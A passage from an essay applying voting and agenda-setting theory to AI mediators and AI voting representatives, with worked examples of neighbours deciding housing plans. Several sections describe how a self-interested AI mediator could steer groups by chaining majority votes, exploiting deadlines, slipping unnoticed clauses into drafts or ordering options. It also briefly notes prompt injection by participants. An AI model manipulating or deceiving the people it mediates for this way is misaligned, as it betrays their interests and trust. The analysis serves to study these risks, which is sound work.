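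General-purpose models did worse on similar data. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, asked three families of models to reproduce the policy choices of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. In Chile, the models agreed with the person they were imitating only 51% to 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. On a held-out set of the Chilean choices, picking whichever proposal was more popular in the remaining choices was right 68% of the time.

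Knowing how popular each plan is would help a mediator find a proposal that passes, but not work out how to lead a group in a circle. A single popularity score ranks all the plans from best to worst, and a ranking has no cycles. To find the path that took neighbours A, B and C to four homes, the mediator had to know which two of them would support each change.

In a large group, the mediator needs to know how views are spread out, but not who holds which view. Three distant camps and one tight cluster can have the same average, but the yolk is large for the camps and may be tiny for the cluster. Models are unreliable about this spread. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's main comparisons, the simulated people's positions on a map of policy preferences had at most about a tenth of the variance of the real people's.

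### What a wrong prediction costs

Suppose each of four steps has a 0.9 probability of passing, independently of the others. A setter with a fixed list has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of completing all four. A mediator that can retry a failed step needs an average of 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4, proposals to complete all four.

The fixed list becomes so much less effective because each proposal is designed to beat the one before it. If A, B and C had rejected the first of the four plans that led them to four homes, they would also have rejected the other three and kept the original 120 homes with 60% below market rent. If they had accepted the first plan but rejected the second, they would have stayed at 139 homes with 79% below market rent.

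A probability of 0.9 also requires very good predictions. Suppose the mediator always proposes a plan that it expects exactly two of three people to support, and each of its predictions about their votes is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Accuracy of each predicted vote | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that a fixed list of four passes in full | Average proposals with retries | Chance of finishing within six rounds with retries |
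|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 90% | 66% | 4.4 | 98% |
| 80% | 70% | 25% | 5.7 | 75% |
| 70% | 62% | 14% | 6.5 | 58% |

If the mediator is 70% accurate, giving it two extra rounds and letting it adapt raises its chance of success from 14% to 58%. The table is based on the assumption that voters are myopic and that every retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. An identical proposal would usually fail again, so the mediator has to change the proposal each time.

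The mediator can learn from a rejection what to change. If B rejected 139 homes with 79% because B wanted 158 homes, not 160, the mediator could next propose 137 homes with 77%, which B and C would support. Each person's vote shows which side of the halfway line between the two plans their ideal point lies on. A few votes can therefore narrow down what someone wants, though in a secret ballot the mediator learns only the totals.

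The mediator can also learn about voters without using up a round. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts people's support for policies from a 45-minute interview, shows them the prediction and lets them correct it. Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar check for the Habermas Machine. Such checks are a sensible way to stop a fair mediator from misrepresenting people, but they would also give a mediator with an aim of its own the information it needed.

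### When the mediator thinks people are more alike than they are

Prediction errors aren't always independent. Models often predict that people are more alike than they are, and such errors protect voters less than one might expect. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) treats an AI's estimate of a person's preference as a weighted average of the person's true preference and the AI's estimate for people in general.

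Suppose a mediator gives these two equal weight, and estimates that people in general want 120 homes with 60% below market rent, which is also the average of A's, B's and C's ideal points. It then places each neighbour's ideal point half as far from that average as it really is. For example, it estimates that B wants 140 homes with 50% below market rent, when B really wants 160 with 40%. Using these wrong ideal points, McKelvey's method produces the proposals below. The last column shows the true gain of whichever supporter gains less, counting one percentage point as one home.

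| Plan | Votes for | Smaller gain, in homes |
|---|---|---|
| 129 homes, 69% | B and C | 2.3 |
| 129 homes, 32% | A and B | 10.4 |
| 157 homes, 60% | B and C | 4.3 |
| 64 homes, 60% | A and C | 15.8 |

All four proposals pass, and all three neighbours like the final plan less than the original. The final plan is only about half as far from the centre as the four-home plan was, because the mediator underestimated how far it could go at each step. But the smaller steps also gave its supporters larger gains, so the sequence would work even if people ignored gains of up to two homes.

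This mediator was at least right about who wanted more homes and who wanted a higher share, but real models may get that wrong too. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's Chilean data, the models' account of which proposals appeal to the same people had very little relation to the actual pattern among humans.

### Voters who hide or misstate their views

People may not tell the mediator what they want. In Chen and colleagues' model, explaining their preferences to an AI takes effort, so two people who differ from the AI's expectations in the same direction can each leave the explaining to the other. People who differ in opposite directions explain more, to stop the decision from moving away from them. If the model is right, a mediator will tend to know most about people who disagree with each other, which is what a setter needs to know.

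That model lets people withhold information but not lie. Suppose B wants 160 homes but claims to want 180. A mediator that believes B will start with about 143 homes and 91% below market rent, which A and B would both reject. If the mediator is following a fixed list of proposals, B's exaggeration stops it at the first vote. A mediator that adapts can infer from the rejection that B's vote doesn't match B's claim. To hide the lie, B would have to vote consistently with it, which means sometimes rejecting plans that B would like.

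People could also attack the software. Gudiño-Rosero studies "prompt injection", in which a participant writes an opinion containing text designed to make the model amplify one view or suppress another. A mediator that reads free text is exposed to this, unlike the setter in the formal models.

### How many rounds people will sit through

The Habermas Machine's two rounds took about 15 minutes per question. At that pace, the nine votes needed to lead the five neighbours 40 units from their centre would take more than an hour. Yes-or-no votes would be faster, but people would still have to read each draft and compare it with the last one.

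In the theorem for a setter that adapts, the number of rounds that is always enough can be almost as large as the number of possible plans, though a setter may need far fewer. With three issues and 20 options for each, that number is 7,999, which would take about 1,000 hours at the Habermas Machine's pace. Software agents that needed one second per round would finish in under two and a quarter hours, so they could complete many sequences that people would not have the patience for.

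### Letting an AI representative vote

*Habermolt* describes a platform where AI agents write and rank statements for people. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. The agent looks for new discussions on a schedule the user sets, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion. The discussions are open-ended, and the user need not be present or know that they are happening. When *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

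The agents' opinions were more alike than their users' views probably were. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. These comparisons were not randomised, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

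If agents' preferences are closer together than their users', the yolk is smaller and each vote can move the group less far. This offers little protection when votes take almost no time or effort, because the mediator can hold more of them. If the agents all leaned towards their model's usual opinion, the yolk's centre would also shift away from where the users' own preferences would put it, so an outcome that was central for the agents could be far from what their users wanted.

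Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents revised one. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that agents voting for shareholders should report each decision with reasons, so that shareholders can correct them. This could work for a few votes a year, but not for 7,999, because nobody would read that many explanations.

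Representatives could also give a mediator influence that the formal models leave out. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia found that swapping the order in which a model saw two proposals changed 12% to 31% of its choices. Some models favoured the first option and others the second. If most representatives ran on the same model, a mediator could win a close vote just by choosing which plan to list first.

### Whether representatives would look ahead

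Software could look ahead more easily than people can, because it can work backwards from a known last round without getting tired. *Habermolt*'s agents can also read every opinion in a discussion, so they come closer to meeting Ali and colleagues' assumption that everyone knows everyone's preferences. But there is little evidence on whether language models look ahead when they vote.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models vote strategically in a single election. A model sees its assigned preferences, the other four voters' ballots and the voting rule, and then submits a ballot. The test includes 600 elections under five rules, and in half of them the model could get a better result by voting insincerely. Different versions of the instructions ask the model to be sincere, to be strategic,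 to remember the civic value of honesty, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

The benchmark paper reports no results for language models, only reference points. For example, a random ballot would improve the result in 22% of the elections where an improvement is possible. Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that a model can reason through a series of votes, as Ali and colleagues' voters do.

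It is also unclear whether a representative should look ahead. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines good representation as producing the same collective outcome as if the person had taken part. By that standard, a faithful agent for a myopic voter votes myopically. A different instruction can change the vote. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), for example, a model votes one way as a person's delegate and another way as a trustee for their interests.

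The choice affects which of the formal results applies:

- If representatives are myopic, cheap rounds favour McKelvey's position. Feld and colleagues' limit on each step still holds, but 4.5 homes per vote is not much of a limit over hundreds of votes.
- If they all look ahead and the mediator adapts, Ali and colleagues' result becomes more relevant, because delegation supplies both the foresight and the rounds.
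- If they look ahead and the group has fixed the list of proposals, Shepsle and Weingast's limit applies however long the list is.

The setter could succeed or fail with a mix of myopic and far-sighted agents, as in the four-plan example, where it failed in half of the cases.

Agents may also act on differences that people would ignore. An agent with a numerical estimate of its user's preferences has no reason to turn down a gain of half a home unless someone tells it to. Users could set a minimum gain, which an agent could apply more consistently than a person would. Agents might also make binding promises to each other, which Ali and colleagues' voters can't do.

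### Points in the text that readers miss

A written plan for the site covers much more than homes and rents. It might specify how long the rents stay below market, who manages the building, who pays for repairs and what happens if costs rise. Ali and colleagues' setter needs at least three issues to be almost sure of reaching its favourite, and a page of text can easily contain a dozen.

But an extra issue helps that setter only if voters notice it. In the parking example, C voted for a plan because it added seven spaces. If C had read only the numbers for homes and rents, the added spaces would not have won C's vote.

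A mediator can also benefit more directly from points that people miss. Suppose a draft moves the number of homes slightly towards what A and B want, but also changes "permanently below market rent" to "below market rent for ten years". If A and B don't notice the second change, they will vote for the draft, even if they would have hated that change. The mediator gets what it wants in one round, without a cycle or a bad default, because the voters misunderstand the plan. The limits based on the yolk don't apply here, since they assume that people vote on the whole plan.

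Approval also tended to favour vague texts in *Habermolt*, which compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions, with two language models as judges. Asking a model to be specific produced the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on, but more agents preferred the platform's usual winners, which were vaguer. Naming who must act, how or by when gives people something to object to. A mediator with an aim might therefore win approval for a general statement first and add the details in later drafts, when people are reading less carefully.

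An AI representative would probably notice the ten-year clause, since it can compare every word of two drafts. But if the interview never covered how long the rents should stay low, the agent would have to guess its user's view of the clause, and the guess might reflect the model's usual opinion more than anything the user had said.

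## How the required majority, the deadline and rival proposers change the answer

A voting rule that requires more than a bare majority can stop the cycles that McKelvey's setter exploits. After Cara raised her preferred share to 70%, three of the five neighbours could always agree on a plan they liked better than Ann's. But no change to Ann's plan appeals to more than three of them, so nothing can replace it if a proposal needs four votes.

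A known deadline can make an agenda setter stronger, and letting more people make proposals can give all the power to whoever proposes last.

### How large a majority guarantees a stable plan

Greenberg (1979) proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that with *d* issues, some plan is always unbeaten if the required share of the votes exceeds *d*/(*d* + 1). That means more than half for one issue, more than two-thirds for two and more than three-quarters for three. He assumed that the possible plans form a bounded region without gaps or dents, and that a tiny change in a plan never causes a sudden jump in how much someone likes it. He also assumed that nobody likes a compromise between two plans less than both originals.

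Suppose voters prefer whichever plan is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance. With two issues, there is always a point for which every straight line through it has at least a third of the ideal points on each side, counting those on the line as belonging to both sides. Suppose this point is the default and a mediator proposes a rival. Take the line through the default that is perpendicular to the direction of the rival. Voters whose ideal points are on this line or on the side away from the rival are closer to the default. They make up at least a third of the electorate, so the rival can't win more than two-thirds of the vote. With three issues the guaranteed share of no votes falls to a quarter, and with *d* issues it is 1/(*d* + 1).

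No lower threshold works for every group. Neighbours A, B and C are deciding two issues, and for any plan, two of them prefer an alternative. A rule requiring at least two-thirds therefore leaves them with no stable plan, while a rule requiring more than two-thirds would mean unanimity. A plan that settles a dozen issues needs a threshold above 12/13, or about 92%, which means unanimity in any group of fewer than 14 people.

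Large groups may need a much smaller majority. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) considered a population large enough for its ideal points to form a continuous distribution. They assumed that people judge plans by straight-line distance from their ideal points and that opinions form a single broad hump, meaning that the density of ideal points halfway between two spots is at least the average of the densities at those spots. Under these assumptions, no rival plan can win 64% of the vote against the average of everyone's ideal points, however many issues there are.

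Suppose thousands of residents have ideal points spread evenly over the triangle between A, B and C. The average of those points is 120 homes with 60% below market rent, which was the three neighbours' original default. The most lopsided line through that point runs parallel to an edge of the triangle and has five-ninths of the residents on one side. So no proposal can win more than about 56% of the vote against the default, and a 56% rule would be enough to protect it.

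If 303 residents instead form three equal blocs at A, B and C, any proposal that two blocs support wins 202 votes, or 67%, so a 64% rule doesn't stop the sequence that led to four homes. Caplin and Nalebuff's assumption excludes populations like this one, which has three peaks of opinion and nobody in between.

Both theorems establish that a stable plan exists, but not that a group will reach it. Suppose the five neighbours require four votes, start from the permitted 80 homes with 20% below market rent, and face a setter who wants 35 homes with 85%. Everyone except Dan prefers the setter's plan to the permitted one, so it passes four to one, although 85% is a higher share than any neighbour wanted. Ann's plan would have been unbeatable if the group had started from it, but the setter has no reason to propose it.

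### Dividing money under a supermajority rule

The protection disappears when a group is dividing something like money. Ali and colleagues define such problems by two conditions. First, if someone could be getting more, either another person is getting more than the minimum or the group is wasting something. Second, if anyone has more than the minimum, the group could take some of it and make everyone else better off.

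Under these conditions, a setter who adapts can get everything under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, if there are enough rounds and the earlier assumption about ties holds. The setter never needs more rounds than there are voters, even if the rule gives some people more weight than others. For example, nine rounds are enough in a group of nine that requires eight votes.

This is compatible with Greenberg's theorem because dividing a fund involves many issues. With *n* voters and a setter, *n* shares can vary separately, and the last is the remainder. Greenberg's threshold is then *n*/(*n* + 1). A rule without vetoes can require at most *n* − 1 of *n* votes, which is always below that threshold. With nine voters, eight votes are 88.9% and the threshold is 90%, so only unanimity meets his condition. Caplin and Nalebuff's assumption does not hold either, because each person wants the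 whole fund, which puts their ideal points as far apart as possible.

The four-vote rule therefore protects Ann's plan only while proposals are limited to homes and rents. If proposals could also include payments, and the setter valued money, it could get its favourite combination of plan and payments within five rounds.

### What unanimity prevents

If every proposal needs everyone's vote, nobody can end up with a plan they like less than the default, whether or not people look ahead. In the earlier example with a £100,000 fund, everyone would keep their default share. If only A had a veto and a proposal also needed one other vote, A would keep £40,000 and the setter could take the rest in two rounds.

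Unanimity also makes repetition useless to a setter who knows what people want. In Ali and colleagues' analysis of a finite set of plans, which covers every voting rule, each extra round under unanimity can only lead to an outcome that everyone prefers to the previous one. If everyone prefers the second plan to the first, and the first to the default, they all prefer the second plan to the default, so the setter could have proposed it at the start.

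The setter still has whatever power a bad default gives it. Suppose that A, B and C start with four homes, 60% of them at below-market rent, and the setter wants 50 homes with none at below-market rent. C would reject the setter's favourite plan, but all three would accept 54 homes with 7% at below-market rent. If one percentage point counts as one home, that plan is only about eight homes away from the setter's favourite.

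| Plan | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 homes, 60% (the default) | 98 | 157 | 104.0 |
| 54 homes, 7% | 57 | 111 | 103.8 |
| 100 homes, 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The last row is A's favourite plan, and all three neighbours prefer it to the one they have just approved unanimously. They don't get it because only the setter can make proposals.

When the default is better, a unanimity rule blocks the neighbours as well as the setter. Starting from 120 homes with 60%, any change makes at least one of the three worse off, so nothing can pass, not even a change that would help two people a great deal and barely hurt the third.

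### Why a known last round helps the setter

When voters look ahead, a setter who adapts gains from a deadline because it can't revise the plan after the last vote. Ali and colleagues show this by removing the last round from their four-plan example. The setter ranks the plans W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Majorities of voters prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X, but a majority also prefers Y to W.

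Without a fixed last round, voting ends when the setter proposes the current default or voters reject a proposal. The table compares the outcomes.

| Default | One round | Three rounds | No fixed last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | W | Y |
| Y | X | W | Y |
| X | W | W | W |

Suppose the group has reached Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X and would pass it if only one vote remained. But if voting can continue, the setter will replace X with W as soon as X passes. Voters 2 and 3 prefer Y to W, so they reject X and the group keeps Y. The setter would promise to stop at X, but the voters have no reason to believe it. A fixed last round makes that promise credible, and the setter can use it in earlier rounds to reach W.

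With this deadline effect, the mediator gains because accepting its draft actually ends the talks, whereas in Romer and Rosenthal's model it gains when people think that rejecting the draft would end them.

*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2011) and *Bargaining over an Endogenous Agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) analyse open-ended procedures in general. According to Ali and colleagues, both find that the possible outcomes form a stable set. The setter and a majority never both prefer one plan in the set to another, but for every plan outside the set, there is a plan inside it that both prefer. In the example, the set consists of W and Y. The setter gets its favourite among the plans in the set that a majority likes at least as much as the default.

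Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of plans and no ties, an open-ended procedure never leaves the setter better off than a single proposal would. Adding rounds never hurts the setter if their number is fixed and known. A setter may therefore want several rounds but not an unlimited number. Starting from Y, the setter gets X with one round, W with two or more, and only Y if voting is open-ended.

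The models assume that people base their behaviour only on the current default and that everyone would hate never reaching a decision. They also assume that voters look ahead, and an open-ended procedure protects only voters who do. Myopic voters would pass Y, X and W in turn, so for them the procedure just removes the limit on the number of rounds.

An uncertain deadline can work like no deadline if each round has a small chance of being the last and the number of rounds has no upper limit. This protects voters from the setter only until people learn when voting will stop. When a group is dividing money by majority rule, three rounds' notice is enough for the setter to take everything. Ali and colleagues suggest that a setter might create a crisis to produce a deadline, or tie its proposal to a decision that already has one, such as raising a government's debt limit.

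A mediator that announced a deadline would have to make people believe it. If the mediator could call another vote after the supposed last one, voter 2 would still have reason to reject X. A date set by the council would be more convincing than one set by the mediator.

If the first proposal to pass is final, far-sighted voters lose the protection that a fixed list gives them. In the four-plan example, the setter can announce that it will propose W, then X, then Y. Voters know that Y would beat Z in the last vote, so a majority would choose X over Y in the vote before, and therefore a majority chooses W over X in the first vote. The setter can pass any plan that some chain of majority votes can reach by listing the chain backwards.

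### When the last proposer gets everything

Sharing the right to propose doesn't necessarily spread power. Bernheim and colleagues study groups of five or more in which members take turns proposing. The order is known in advance, each plan that passes becomes the new default, and voters look ahead. Each member has a project that benefits only them but imposes a cost on everyone.

Suppose each of the five neighbours wants a project worth £8,000 to them, and every project costs each neighbour about £1,000. Ann's project is the cheapest by a small margin, followed by Bill's, Cara's, Dan's and Eve's. By default, the group funds nothing. If Eve makes the only proposal, she needs two other votes, so she adds Ann's and Bill's projects to her own.

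Now suppose Dan proposes funding only Eve's project before Eve makes a proposal. If this passes, Eve will leave it in place, and if it fails, she will propose the package with Ann and Bill.

| Vote on Dan's proposal | Projects funded | Ann | Bill | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Eve's | −£1,000 | −£1,000 | −£1,000 | −£1,000 | +£7,000 |
| No | Ann's, Bill's and Eve's | +£5,000 | +£5,000 | −£3,000 | −£3,000 | +£5,000 |

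Cara and Dan would rather lose £1,000 than £3,000, so they vote yes with Eve. The group funds only Eve's project, which leaves the other four worse off than if the group had never met.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the last proposer always gets this outcome if enough people make proposals. In a group of five, it is enough for four people to propose, in any order, or for the last proposer to have two turns. With fewer proposers the result isn't certain, but they find that most orders still produce it. A reform that gives everyone a turn can therefore concentrate power in the last proposer, when a single proposal would have spread it over a majority.

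The last proposer's power depends on seeing the default before choosing what to propose. If Eve had to commit in advance to proposing only her own project, rejecting Dan's proposal would no longer lead to the package with Ann and Bill. The other four would vote no both times, and the group would fund nothing.

The theorem fails for groups of three. In one of Bernheim and colleagues' three-person examples, the group funds either the first proposer's project alone or the other two people's projects, depending on the default. They call this exception a technical curiosity because most groups that make collective decisions are larger, but groups of three are common enough in mediation for it to matter there.

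A group has one protection when its members make the proposals that it lacks with an outside setter. Under Bernheim and colleagues' assumptions, the group never ends up with a plan that every member likes less than some other available plan, because the last proposer is a member and would have proposed the better one. In Ali and colleagues' example, by contrast, all three voters prefer Z to the final outcome, W, which only the outside setter likes.

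If a mediator let neighbours propose plans but wrote the final draft itself, it would be in much the same position as Eve. Bernheim and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that case directly, because their last proposer has a vote and pays a share of the costs.

### Random proposers and a single issue

Rival proposals work much better when one plan beats all others. Bernheim and colleagues show that a group then adopts this plan if a majority of its members get to make proposals, or if at least one proposer likes it best. Each proposer could get the unbeaten plan passed, so each can secure an outcome they like at least as much. If most members have had a turn, any other outcome would need most members to prefer it to the unbeaten plan, which is impossible.

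So when the neighbours decide only the below-market share, Ann's 50% wins if she, or any three of them, get a turn to propose. A single setter starting from a default of 20% could have obtained 80%.

The order of proposers doesn't have to be known. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) studies a large population that decides one issue over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen person proposes a plan to replace the default. Everyone knows how opinions are distributed, and people's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance from their favourite.

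The same incentives appear with five people. Suppose Eve, who wants 80%, makes the first of two proposals, and the default is 20%. She could pass 80% if ties go to the proposal. But the second proposer is equally likely to be any of the five, and each could then pass their own favourite.

| Eve's proposal | Possible final shares | Eve's average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% | 1,300 |
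| 60% | 40%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 60% | 980 |
| 50% | 50% | 900 |

Eve does best by proposing Ann's favourite, because nothing can beat it in the second round. Her caution depends on how much she dislikes the worst outcomes. If her dislike grew only in proportion to distance, she would be indifferent between proposing 80% and 50%.

Gersbach and Valkanova find that, if opinions aren't too lopsided, everyone except people with extreme views proposes the median favourite in every round but the last. Two rounds are enough to reach it if the median and average opinions are close together, or if either the initial default or the first proposer isn't extreme. The winner in each round is the same whether people look ahead or simply vote for the plan they prefer, so the procedure avoids the uncertainty about foresight that affects most of the other results.

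*Propose or Vote* describes a procedure in which each member can either vote or give up their vote to make a proposal. If only one person proposes, that proposal takes effect automatically. If several do, the procedure picks two of them at random and the remaining members choose between their proposals.

With an odd number of people, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes. If Dan, who wants 20%, also proposed, Bill, Cara and Eve would vote for Ann's 50% and he would gain nothing. An even number can produce a worse equilibrium. Suppose four people want 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The two who want 10% and 90% can propose while the other two vote, which leads to a tie and a coin toss between 10% and 90%. To avoid this, *Propose or Vote* adds a machine as an extra voter, with a randomly chosen favourite, whenever the number of people is even. It also replaces the random choice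 of two proposals with a series of votes that eliminates all but one. The median member's favourite is then the only equilibrium outcome.

Both procedures depend on there being only one issue. With several, there is usually no unbeaten plan for Eve to fall back on, so the incentive to propose a moderate plan may be much weaker.

### When arguments replace votes

A mediator may also lead a discussion in which people reach a decision without voting on each proposal. Chung and Duggan model this by treating each argument as a ranking of the possible positions. In their example, a family chooses between three cars.

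| Argument | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Luxury sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Cost | Minivan | Sports car | Luxury sedan |
| Performance | Sports car | Luxury sedan | Minivan |

In a *myopic discussion*, a new position replaces the current one whenever the argument someone has just raised favours it. Fuel economy could move the family from the sports car to the minivan and then to the sedan. Cost would move them back to the sports car and then to the minivan, and performance would move them to the sedan and back to the sports car. They could repeat this forever. If people keep raising every argument, the discussion can settle only on a position that no argument counts against, and here there isn't one.

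This is even less stable than majority voting, because a single argument is enough to change the position. Chung and Duggan show that such a discussion can keep returning to positions even when there is an alternative that is better by every argument.

In a *constructive discussion*, people can also reuse an argument only to introduce a position that it ranks above the one it last justified. Each argument can therefore only move up its own ranking, so the discussion must end. If the family starts with the sedan, cost can lead them to the minivan, performance to the sports car and fuel economy back to the sedan. Every argument has then justified its top choice, so nobody can introduce anything else.

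The final position is always the best one by some argument, and the order of the arguments determines which. If someone raises cost last instead, the family can end up with the minivan. A mediator that controlled the order could lead the family to any of the three cars by saving the argument that favours it most until last. It would still have less power than McKelvey's setter, because it couldn't lead the family to a car that wasn't the best by any argument.

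In a *debate*, two people with exactly opposite preferences take turns choosing which position and argument to raise. The no-backtracking rule still applies. Suppose the wife prefers the sports car, then the sedan, then the minivan, and the husband has the reverse ranking. If she opened with the sports car by arguing for performance, he could replace it with the sedan by arguing for fuel economy. Only the cost argument would then remain, and it would lead to the minivan, her last choice.

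She does better to propose the minivan herself, arguing that it is the cheapest. This uses up the cost argument while another car can still replace the minivan. For the same reason, the husband then proposes the sports car, arguing for its performance. Fuel economy is the only argument left, so they end up with the sedan, the second choice of both.

Chung and Duggan prove that every such debate ends at the same compromise, whatever the starting position. The compromise is the middle position when the top choices of all the arguments are lined up in the order of one person's preferences. If an even number of arguments leaves two middle positions, the first speaker gets the one they prefer.

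The debate settles on one position because neither person controls the order alone and each can anticipate the other's replies. This requires both to know each other's preferences and accept how every argument ranks the cars. Chung and Duggan prove the result for two people who disagree about every pair of positions, so it doesn't directly cover five neighbours who disagree in different ways.

The compromise also depends on which arguments count. If someone added seating and luggage space as separate arguments, and the minivan was best on both, it would rank first on three of the five arguments and the debate would end with the minivan. A mediator who drew up the list of arguments could therefore change the result without choosing the order or proposing a car.
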